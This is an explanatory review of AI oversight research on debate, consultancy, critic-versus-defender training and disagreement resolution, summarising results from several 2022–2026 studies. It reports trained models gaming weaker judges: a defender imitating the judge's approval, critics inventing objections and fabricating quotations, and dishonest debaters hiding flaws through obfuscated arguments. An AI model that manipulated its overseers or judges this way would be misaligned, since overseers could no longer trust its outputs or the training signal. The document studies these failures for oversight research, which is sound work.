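Assigned consultancy makes a single adviser look worse than an overseer would normally find it. It would be sensible to defer to an adviser who is usually right, but in assigned consultancy a coin toss decides which answer the adviser defends, so the adviser can't be usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people overseeing AI, says this arrangement can cause automation bias, or excessive deference to a machine, and studies open consultancy instead. Kenton and colleagues also call assigned consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

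Debate's ten-point lead in the experiment by Michael and colleagues depends on an unusually unreliable adviser, a consultant who defends the right answer only half the time. Judges advised by a consultant were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest. If half of the consultants were honest, judges were right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. If consultants instead defended the right answer 90% of the time, and judges behaved as they did in the experiment, accuracy would be 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%, which matches debate. A judge who simply believed the consultant would score 90%.

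The coin toss matters much less if the verdicts are used as a training reward. The reward gap matters instead, meaning how much more often the judge accepts a right answer than a wrong one, and it doesn't depend on what share of the answers are right. When consultants or debaters defend right and wrong answers equally often, the judge's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so the reward gap is twice the accuracy minus one. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, the gap was 0.56 in consultancy and 0.76 in debate. For their model judges, it was 0.08 and 0.52. These experiments can therefore give a fair picture of an opponent's value in training a model, even though they exaggerate its value to someone seeking advice.

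Roger's open consultancy also relies on training, which pushes the consultant towards the right answer where that answer is easier to argue. But if the cases for the right and wrong answers are equally convincing, a consultant with bad aims can choose the wrong answer every time and lose nothing.

The scheme therefore depends on whether a judge who hears only one side finds it more convincing when it is true. The right answer had an advantage of 56 percentage points with Khan and colleagues' human judges, but only eight with the model judges. Eight points might be enough if the advantage held on nearly every question, but an average that small could also include many questions on which the wrong case was stronger. A judge might accept a good argument that the group in step 112 is linear, but would also have accepted an equally good argument that it isn't. Hearing both arguments at least shows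 the judge that one of them must be wrong.

Kenton and colleagues' open protocols, in which the assistant defends the answer it would have given anyway, are relevant here even though they involved no training. That answer was right on 88% of the hidden-article questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's choice about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, they accepted right choices somewhat less often and wrong choices much less often.

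Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both protocols, and weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy. An invented example shows how this can happen while debate still gives the better training signal. Suppose the assistant chooses the right answer 84% of the time. A judge in consultancy accepts 90% of its choices, whether right or wrong, and is 77% accurate with a reward gap of zero. A judge in debate accepts 80% of the right choices and 50% of the wrong ones, and is 75% accurate with a gap of 0.3. An overseer who wanted only answers would do best to accept every choice the assistant made, without using either protocol, and would be right 84% of the time. A developer who trained on the consultancy verdicts would reward wrong answers at the same rate as right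 ones.

Judges also did worse against a consultant that had chosen a wrong answer than against one that had been assigned it. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to models choosing wrong answers on questions that are harder than average. Gaps measured by assigning answers with a coin toss may therefore be too generous, for both debate and consultancy, because in training the judge will face the mistakes a strong model actually makes.

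### People judging claims about science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people that used no hidden text. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, each with ten pairs of rival statements. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for research and then gave up on the idea as unworkable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose a statement, then either read one debate or questioned one consultant with an assigned side, and then chose again.

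Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who only read a debate, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final accuracy was within sampling error of 50%. Some of the improvement could be a return to the average after an unlucky start.

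Two other groups, who read debates in the same way before discussing them, make that explanation less likely. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither change was significant alone. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Fifty-eight people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 25 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Debate therefore seems to improve accuracy, but about four in ten people still had the wrong answer afterwards.

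Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy stayed the same. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and confident judgments were more often right. Among people who read a debate alone or before discussing it with other participants, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. An overseer could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the rest elsewhere. The pattern was stronger among Khan and colleagues' human judges. In debates without questions from the judge, dropping verdicts below 75% confidence left verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those were right.

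Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that people's existing beliefs would be weak. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change. For COVID-19, they used 121 claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10%. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved by up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, whereas sceptical judges, who more often started out wrong, improved by 4.7%.

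This pattern fits the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues. Debate still moved the sceptics in the right direction, but it helped least where correction was most needed. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, found larger gains among people who began with a false general belief about the topic (from 20% to 44%) than among those who began with a true one (from 62% to 70%). Weaker beliefs may be easier to correct, but a group that starts at 20% also has much more room to rise, and neither change was statistically significant on its own.

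### Models as judges, and judges in groups

Replacing the human judge with a model would make debate far cheaper, and a developer who wants thousands of verdicts for training has little alternative. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. It fell by a similar amount, from 84.4% to 76.6%, after the model heard a single consultant. GPT-4o and two Gemini models barely changed. All three small open models they tested got worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

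These judges already knew many of the answers, so debate had little to add and could talk them out of what they knew. To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers also told the models what to believe about each topic. Debates seemed to reinforce Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Hearing a single consultant instead moved its accuracy towards the middle, from 92% to 75% with a true belief and from 11% to 21% with a false one, as if it were deferring to whichever side it heard. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved after a debate whether its assigned belief was true or false. The researchers told the models both to hold a view and to revise it for good reasons, so some of these differences may reflect how each model reconciled the two instructions.

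Rahman and colleagues had more success with model judges. Models they prompted to take on a human-like persona reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a persona. Neither paper gives a rule for predicting which models will judge well, so a developer would have to test each candidate on questions with known answers, preferably in debates where it starts out wrong.

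Using several judges helps if their errors differ. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 46% to 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion did not improve accuracy in one experiment, where small groups talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

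Panels of identical models gained little from voting, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. For panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those panels also had varied personas, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety made the difference.

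### Assistants that try to settle their disagreement

In all of these debates, an assistant that had the wrong answer had to keep defending it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when an assistant can change its answer. Their method borrows from human mediation. Two assistants answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or inference on which the disagreement depends. Each then reconsiders how likely its answer is to be right and either keeps it or adopts the other's. This continues until they agree or reach five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

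One assistant might say step 112 is valid and the other that it is invalid, because they disagree about whether the group is linear. In a debate, the assistant that had assumed linearity would have to defend that assumption. Under disagreement resolution, it could check the construction, find that the group isn't linear, and concede.

The researchers used hard multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests, and kept 620 cases in which two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which on their own answered about 20% correctly. These are the averages over the 12 combinations of test, judge and pair of assistants:

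| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two assistants | 49.2% |
| Separate cases from both, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the better assistant's own answers | 64.6% |

Because exactly one assistant was right in each case, choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. The debates therefore gave these judges two candidate answers but no help in choosing between them. The judges did better hearing the two cases separately than hearing a debate in eight of the 12 combinations, which suggests that five turns of rebuttal between fixed positions confused them more than it informed them. *Confirmation bias* likewise cites earlier work with trained debaters in which two separate cases were the strongest baseline. Experiments that compare a debate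 only with a single consultant can't show whether the judge benefited from the rebuttals or just from hearing both sides.

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. Its lead averaged 21 points when GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 were the assistants but only four with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. For the second pair, Jiang and colleagues found that resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed debate by about three with stronger ones, which could evidently make use of an argument between opponents.

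The method works largely by taking the decision away from the judge. The assistants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Nearly all of the remaining errors, more than a third of the cases, must therefore have been what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. In these, the assistant that began with the right answer gives it up, and the judge, seeing two capable assistants agree, has no sign that anything is wrong.

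The overseer therefore still has to trust the assistants. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this by assuming that the assistants follow instructions and reason reliably. They add that a dishonest assistant would do similar damage in a debate. In theory it should do less, because a judge needs only one honest and capable debater to reach the right verdict, whereas a consensus needs the honest assistant to hold out against a partner that never concedes. But the judges in this experiment offered no such protection, because they couldn't tell the better side from the worse even when neither assistant was trying to deceive them.

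Opposition seems to be a drawback when the assistants are honest, because it keeps a mistaken assistant arguing after it could have been corrected. In return, it gives an overseer some protection against an assistant that would mislead a judge if nobody rebutted it, but only if the judge can follow the rebuttal. One could test this directly by instructing one of the two assistants to steer towards the wrong answer without being caught, and comparing how often it succeeds in a debate and in an attempt at agreement. Jiang and colleagues' experiments include no such assistant.

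## A critic against a defender, with fixed models and under training

A debate between advocates needs two rival answers, but an overseer often has a single piece of work to accept or reject. A critic can attack that work without offering an alternative. These unequal roles suit a long proof. The defender of a proof with two hundred steps needs every step to hold, so the critic has to find only one that fails, and the judge has to check only the step the critic names. If each step takes an hour to check, the judge spends one hour instead of two hundred.

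The saving depends on an alleged fault being easier to check than to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar assumption about AI assistance in general, and gives the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm than to find. A critic can settle many disputes about code by giving an input on which the program fails. Step 112 is harder to check, because even after the critic says the group isn't linear, the overseer might need a week of reading to learn whether that is true. The critic would have to break its objection into smaller claims, perhaps by naming a property that all linear groups have and showing that this group lacks it.

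### A critic that gains only from objections

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic only for votes against the solution. Wrong objections carried no penalty, so training pushed the critic to object whether or not the solution was correct.

Instructions did not prevent this, and after training the critic behaved the same way with either of two prompts. One cast it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that change the answer. The other asked for the strongest case against the solution and forbade any suggestion that the solution was right. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Sometimes it pointed to steps the defender had skipped. At other times it quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. These quibbles won a few votes but seldom a majority.

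Kenton and colleagues accept this behaviour because the developer keeps only the defender's first solution and discards the critic. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who may lie as long as the defender ends up producing correct solutions. This is reasonable for a developer who wants a better defender, but it doesn't help an overseer who wants to know whether step 112 is valid, because the critic would call it invalid either way. Invented objections that succeed also weaken training by narrowing the reward gap.

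In Elasky and colleagues' format, the critic can agree with the defender, and it loses if it disputes an answer that the judge finds correct. This discourages the critic from disputing sound work, but also from pointing out a real flaw when the judge might not be convinced.

### Early critic models

OpenAI's first critic models were meant to help human reviewers, not to get work rejected. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. Reviewers who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone. The improvement was similar for flaws that people had planted in summaries to make them misleading.

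The researchers forced the model to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so they used two scores to discard bad critiques, one for whether the summary contained any flaw and one for whether the critique was valid and helpful. They also compared how well models could detect a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. Models were worse at explaining, and the gap showed no clear sign of narrowing as they grew. A critic may therefore fail to report a flaw it has detected even if its reward doesn't favour silence.

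In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to critique code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, knowing which bugs the critiques should find, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

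CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, even though the contractors had instructions to favour accurate critiques that avoided nitpicking. Longer critiques tended to include more real problems and more imaginary ones. Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some, and these teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while inventing fewer. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second trainer preferred the teams' critiques to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. So false alarms occur even when the critic isn't rewarded for rejection, and an opposed reward gives it a further incentive to raise them.

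### Fixed models on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues, who also did no training, tested critics in front of weaker judges. The defender proposed a solution to either a competition programming problem (976 in total), where hidden tests could score the solution, or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle (120 in total), which requires working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. The same model played the critic. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden story to quote from. For comparison, the judge also gave verdicts after open consultancy, in which the defender argued for its own solution unopposed.

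| Defender and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (defender, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Correct verdicts the judge had checked (without, with a critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
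| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect", so both labels count equally. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of answers given the label that deserve it) and recall (the share of answers deserving the label that receive it). If 74% of programs were correct, a judge that accepted all of them would have an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of about 43%.

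The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the last two. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. Based on the published error rates, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 95% of correct programs with or without a critic, but the critic reduced its acceptance of incorrect programs from about 61% to 33%. The reward gap therefore grew from about 0.35 to 0.62. For gpt-oss, the gap was about 0.52 without a critic and 0.53 with one.

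According to Elasky and colleagues, for a pairing to succeed, the critic has to recognise correct answers better than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In both failed pairings, the critic was barely better than the judge or slightly worse. In the successful pairings, a judge with a critique came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so the critic's ability largely determined how well the judge did.

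Being better at checking answers than at producing them did not predict whether a critic helped, because every critic had that advantage, including the two that didn't help.

The judges differed just as sharply. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote out a table of test cases as if the code had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The Qwen3.5-35B judge did better on a problem about constructing a tree. It had accepted the program when there was no critic. After the critic pointed out that one of the program's limits was too low, the judge tried an input that neither assistant had used and found the failure.

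Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. The table's checking rates come from a review by Claude Opus, and no person has yet confirmed a sample of its ratings.

Even critics that could agree made mistakes. They missed between about a fifth and a half of the flawed answers, depending on the pairing. They also objected to 1–3% of the correct puzzle solutions and 4–16% of the correct programs. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a false objection can pass for a real one. In one case, a critic traced a correct program line by line but skipped an instruction that reduced a counter, so it got the wrong output. When the defender pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge that only reads the program may miss this error, which running the program would reveal immediately.

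The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 without a critic rose from 69% to about 81%, while with a critic it stayed at about 84%. The critic's contribution fell from 14 points to 3. The smaller judge's instructions also exaggerated the gain. They told it to treat the defender's arguments as biased, which led it to reject correct programs when there was no critic. With simpler instructions, the critic added 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure for that pairing.

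A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. For Claude Opus, stopping after the first critique cut the estimated cost per puzzle from $1.55 to $0.76. On code, using a second independent defender instead of a critic made no reliable difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

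One advantage of code and puzzles over step 112 is that a program or grid is simply right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main tests after some pilot debates. In one, the defender's final number was correct, but the critic had accepted without checking the claim that the argument depended on. Scoring by the final answer would count that debate as a successful review.

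### Training both roles against a frozen judge

Better verdicts don't guarantee better training, because a model that learns from the verdicts will also learn the judge's weaknesses. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both defender and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, of which the judge could solve about 66% by itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In both roles, the judge saw the model's answers but not its private reasoning.

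The researchers used the answer key to measure progress but kept it out of the reward, except in a comparison run that showed roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

| What determined the defender's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, seeing the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| The judge, seeing the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held near its peak |
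| The answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic's two-point advantage at the peak closes about 45% of the gap between the lone defender and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider what happens after the peak more important. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that maintains its peak accuracy is much safer than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

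Without a critic, the defender learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or an approving critic. The judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, fell steadily for the lone defender but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. The defender facing a critic still took some shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty, but it didn't learn to impersonate the judge or critic.

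Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. For the runs with a critic, the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the defender's solutions. But when they paired defenders and critics from slightly different points in training, neither side seemed to improve much after about 40% of the run. Accuracy had levelled off by then and did not collapse afterwards, which makes it less likely that the defender was just taking longer to learn the same tricks.

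The evidence comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that the critic produced the higher peak, but describes this figure as overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Two remedies without a critic did worse than the plain single-defender method. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and the defender learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the other, the defender had to write its solution in short numbered steps so the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

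The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Numbered steps might have helped more if its task had been to find a bad step. A flawed argument can still reach the right answer, so a judge that finds a flaw then has to solve the problem independently. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. So although the experiment shows that a critic can protect a training signal, it doesn't test the kind of checking that step 112 requires.

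### Keeping the critic from taking over

These results depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques were much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments, and the defender's accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

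Kenton and colleagues also point out that the critic has the advantage of moving second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the defender has to write something that will survive any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage but may also exclude good objections. A critic might need more than 150 words to explain why the group in step 112 isn't linear, and the judge would see only an unsupported assertion.

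The researchers also tried rewarding the critic when the judge reached the right verdict, which requires an answer key. They kept the defender fixed. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them, or the judge may have changed its initial view too rarely. So a critic can have difficulty using what it knows to help the judge, even when it is rewarded for doing so.

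### Telling the assistants to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then instructed the defender to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, and sometimes gave itself away by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Its accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to a similar peak during training. The researchers suspect it was easier to win the judge's approval by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem. Accuracy also recovered without a critic, so the critic didn't cause the defender to ignore the instruction. The critic did keep the judge reliable for longer and raise the defender's peak accuracy.

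Another version of the experiment used a deliberately weakened judge, which had to give its verdict in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first, and a critic told to push that judge towards the wrong conclusion. Throughout training, the critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that did not exist and the judge kept accepting these claims, so the verdicts became less reliable. The defender's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

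Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easy to override, and the result doesn't show what would happen to a model that had acquired a harmful aim in earlier training.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a 2026 research update by Wells and colleagues, who also trained defenders and critics on mathematics with a weaker judge. The defender's accuracy rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

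The two findings can be compatible. Suppose a critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. The judge rejects most correct work, so its verdicts are useless to an overseer who wants a decision. But correct solutions still get more reward on average than incorrect ones, so the defender can keep improving. Accuracy will suffer if the critic becomes equally successful against correct and incorrect solutions, as presumably happened in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

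Differences in problem difficulty may also matter. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B on an older set of mathematics problems that it could already solve almost perfectly, and its solutions were easy to judge. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text), which left room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so it can often earn a reward only through bluster. The DeepMind problems were harder, and the model still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions. The DeepMind team also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

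Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, disagree with the DeepMind study on a different point, which is whether a critic has to improve along with the defender. In 2026 they found little benefit from improving the critic. They generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker judge estimate the chance that each solution was correct after reading each critique. This let them imitate training, without training any models, by favouring the solutions the judge rated highest and the critiques that lowered the judge's estimate the most.

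The method is called best-of-*n*. It draws *n* items at random from a pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. If a pool of *N* items is ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the chance of keeping the item with rank *k* is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the method keeps one of the five solutions the judge rates highest about 65% of the time. Raising *n* optimises the defender more strongly for the judge's approval, and the researchers can do the same for the critic separately.

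On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought almost no further improvement. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest critique usually added little. An overseer could therefore get much of the benefit by asking one critic for several opinions, without training it to win.

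A critique can convince such a judge even when part of it is wrong. In one example, a defender had guessed a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critique called the formula suspicious but gave no case where it failed, and the judge still put the solution's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique tried a network with two branches of one step each and said the answer should be 4, whereas the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because reaching the first end takes one step and crossing to the other takes four more on average. The critique was right that the formula failed but wrong about the correct value, and the judge could not work through the calculation because it had to answer in one word.

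In the DeepMind study, by contrast, preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the defender. The difference may be due to how strongly the defender is optimized. Best-of-*n* can only select from solutions that the model already produces, whereas training can take a trick that was very rare at first and make the model use it on every problem. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks generalize easily. When they used a fifth of the training problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. A trick that works against a fixed critic could therefore work on almost every problem, while a critic that is also learning might expose it.

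Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks of this kind, because it selects solutions to each question separately. The main experiments also used only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter, so the experiments could have missed a small benefit from a better critic. The critics had no private reasoning, and they often raised several false objections before a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them.

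The prompts may also have mattered. Arcadia's critic was fully adversarial from the start because its prompt forbade it to concede, whereas DeepMind's often conceded early in training and became adversarial through its reward. A fixed critic that concedes easily would offer little protection, but Kenton and colleagues don't describe how theirs behaved. Training a defender against a fixed critic that never concedes would help show which explanation is right.

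### What a rebuttal adds

A defender can use a rebuttal to answer false objections or to explain away true ones. With Elasky and colleagues' weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the speeches after the first critique changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but did not make the judge more accurate overall.

The DeepMind team likewise found that a rebuttal did not help its standard judge, but it helped the weakened judge considerably. The weakened judge's verdicts were least reliable with no critic, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable when the defender could also rebut the critique. The rebuttal brought the defender's accuracy close to the level it reached with the standard judge and a critique alone.

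A judge that can't solve the problem has to rely on what the assistants tell it. In the runs where this happened, the critic fabricated quotations, and the judge was easily swayed until the defender could respond. The defender's responses weren't especially good arguments, since it too resorted to capital letters and accusations, but after the defender responded, the judge went back to examining the mathematical details.

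In Arcadia's experiments, a rebuttal improved the defender's accuracy on programming problems and on an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, and it helped more than a comparable amount of extra reasoning before the answer. A rebuttal lowered the defender's accuracy on proofs written for Lean, a proof assistant. The judge accepted more of the proofs, but fewer of the ones it favoured were correct, and the defender would have done better to spend the extra effort on the proof itself.

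## When one side is more capable than the other

In most of the critic experiments, the critic was a copy of the defender, so neither assistant was more capable overall. Two other differences in capability can still weaken a debate. Both assistants may be far more capable than the judge, and hiding a flaw may take much less work than finding it.

The reward-gap model shows how much harm each difference can do. The top row of the table repeats the earlier example, in which the critic reports every flaw it finds. The other rows change the numbers for illustration.

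| Difference in capability | What happens | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | The critic finds 60% of flaws, and the judge upholds 80% of real objections and 20% of spurious ones | 0.36 |
| Defender stronger than critic | The critic finds 30% of flaws and demonstrates them less well, so the judge upholds 60% of real objections | 0.12 |
| Critic stronger than defender | The critic finds 90% of flaws, but the defender can't answer its spurious objections, and the judge upholds 50% of them | 0.27 |
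| Both assistants far stronger than the judge | The judge upholds 60% of real objections and 50% of spurious ones | 0.06 |
| Flaws much easier to hide than to find | The critic finds one flaw in 200 | 0.003 |

The bottom row is the most damaging case. A developer would need more than ten thousand times as many judged pieces of work there as in the top row to tell the acceptance rates of sound and flawed work apart with the same confidence.

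### Equal copies in unequal roles

Self-play is meant to keep the assistants equally strong. If the defender can work out whether the group in step 112 is linear, a copy of it should be able to as well. In an online discussion of later debate protocols, Irving described the requirement as "B knows what A knows", where A makes the argument and B attacks it. If B can see A's reasoning or context and the two models are similar, A shouldn't be able to hide anything. But if A is a very different or stronger model, Irving expects it to find arguments that B can't defend against.

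Two equally capable copies of a model can have jobs of very different difficulty. One copy can multiply two 1,024-bit primes almost instantly, while a copy that sees only the product has no known efficient way to recover them. The critic can also have the easier job, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

Letting the critic read the defender's reasoning would solve the problem of the primes, because the defender wrote the primes down there. It wouldn't help when the defender doesn't know where the flaw is either.

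### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in *Debate update* (2020), when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue where it was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution.

One example is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two unknown primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that the number has factors without finding them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could always identify a false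 claim could keep halving the search range and find a factor after about a thousand steps, but RSA-2048 was chosen to be too hard to factor.

The honest debater can only reply that the dishonest argument must contain an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

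Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They found no such difference in the physics debates. The honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. In one example, the honest side's tree of claims had about 30 entries with less than half of it written out. At the points where the debaters finally disagreed, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

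The same thing could happen with the two-hundred-step proof. Suppose both assistants are confident that its theorem is false, because it conflicts with a pattern they have seen in many similar groups, but neither knows which step fails. The critic could name a step at random and be right once in 200 times, as in the bottom row of the table. Or it could object that the proof contains an error somewhere, but it could make that objection equally well against a sound proof. The judge would then uphold the objection equally often whether it was true or false, so the reward gap would be zero.

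Debate can fail even when the assistants are equally capable. The original guarantee covered assistants with unlimited computing power, which could search every step. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), obfuscation defeats the earlier protocols when the debaters are equally capable but have limited computing power. Making both stronger helps the critic search, but also helps the defender build larger arguments.

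The less capable the judge, the longer the argument has to be, and the more places there are for an error. An expert may recognise an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, and explaining those can take many extra steps. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts can be justifiably 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

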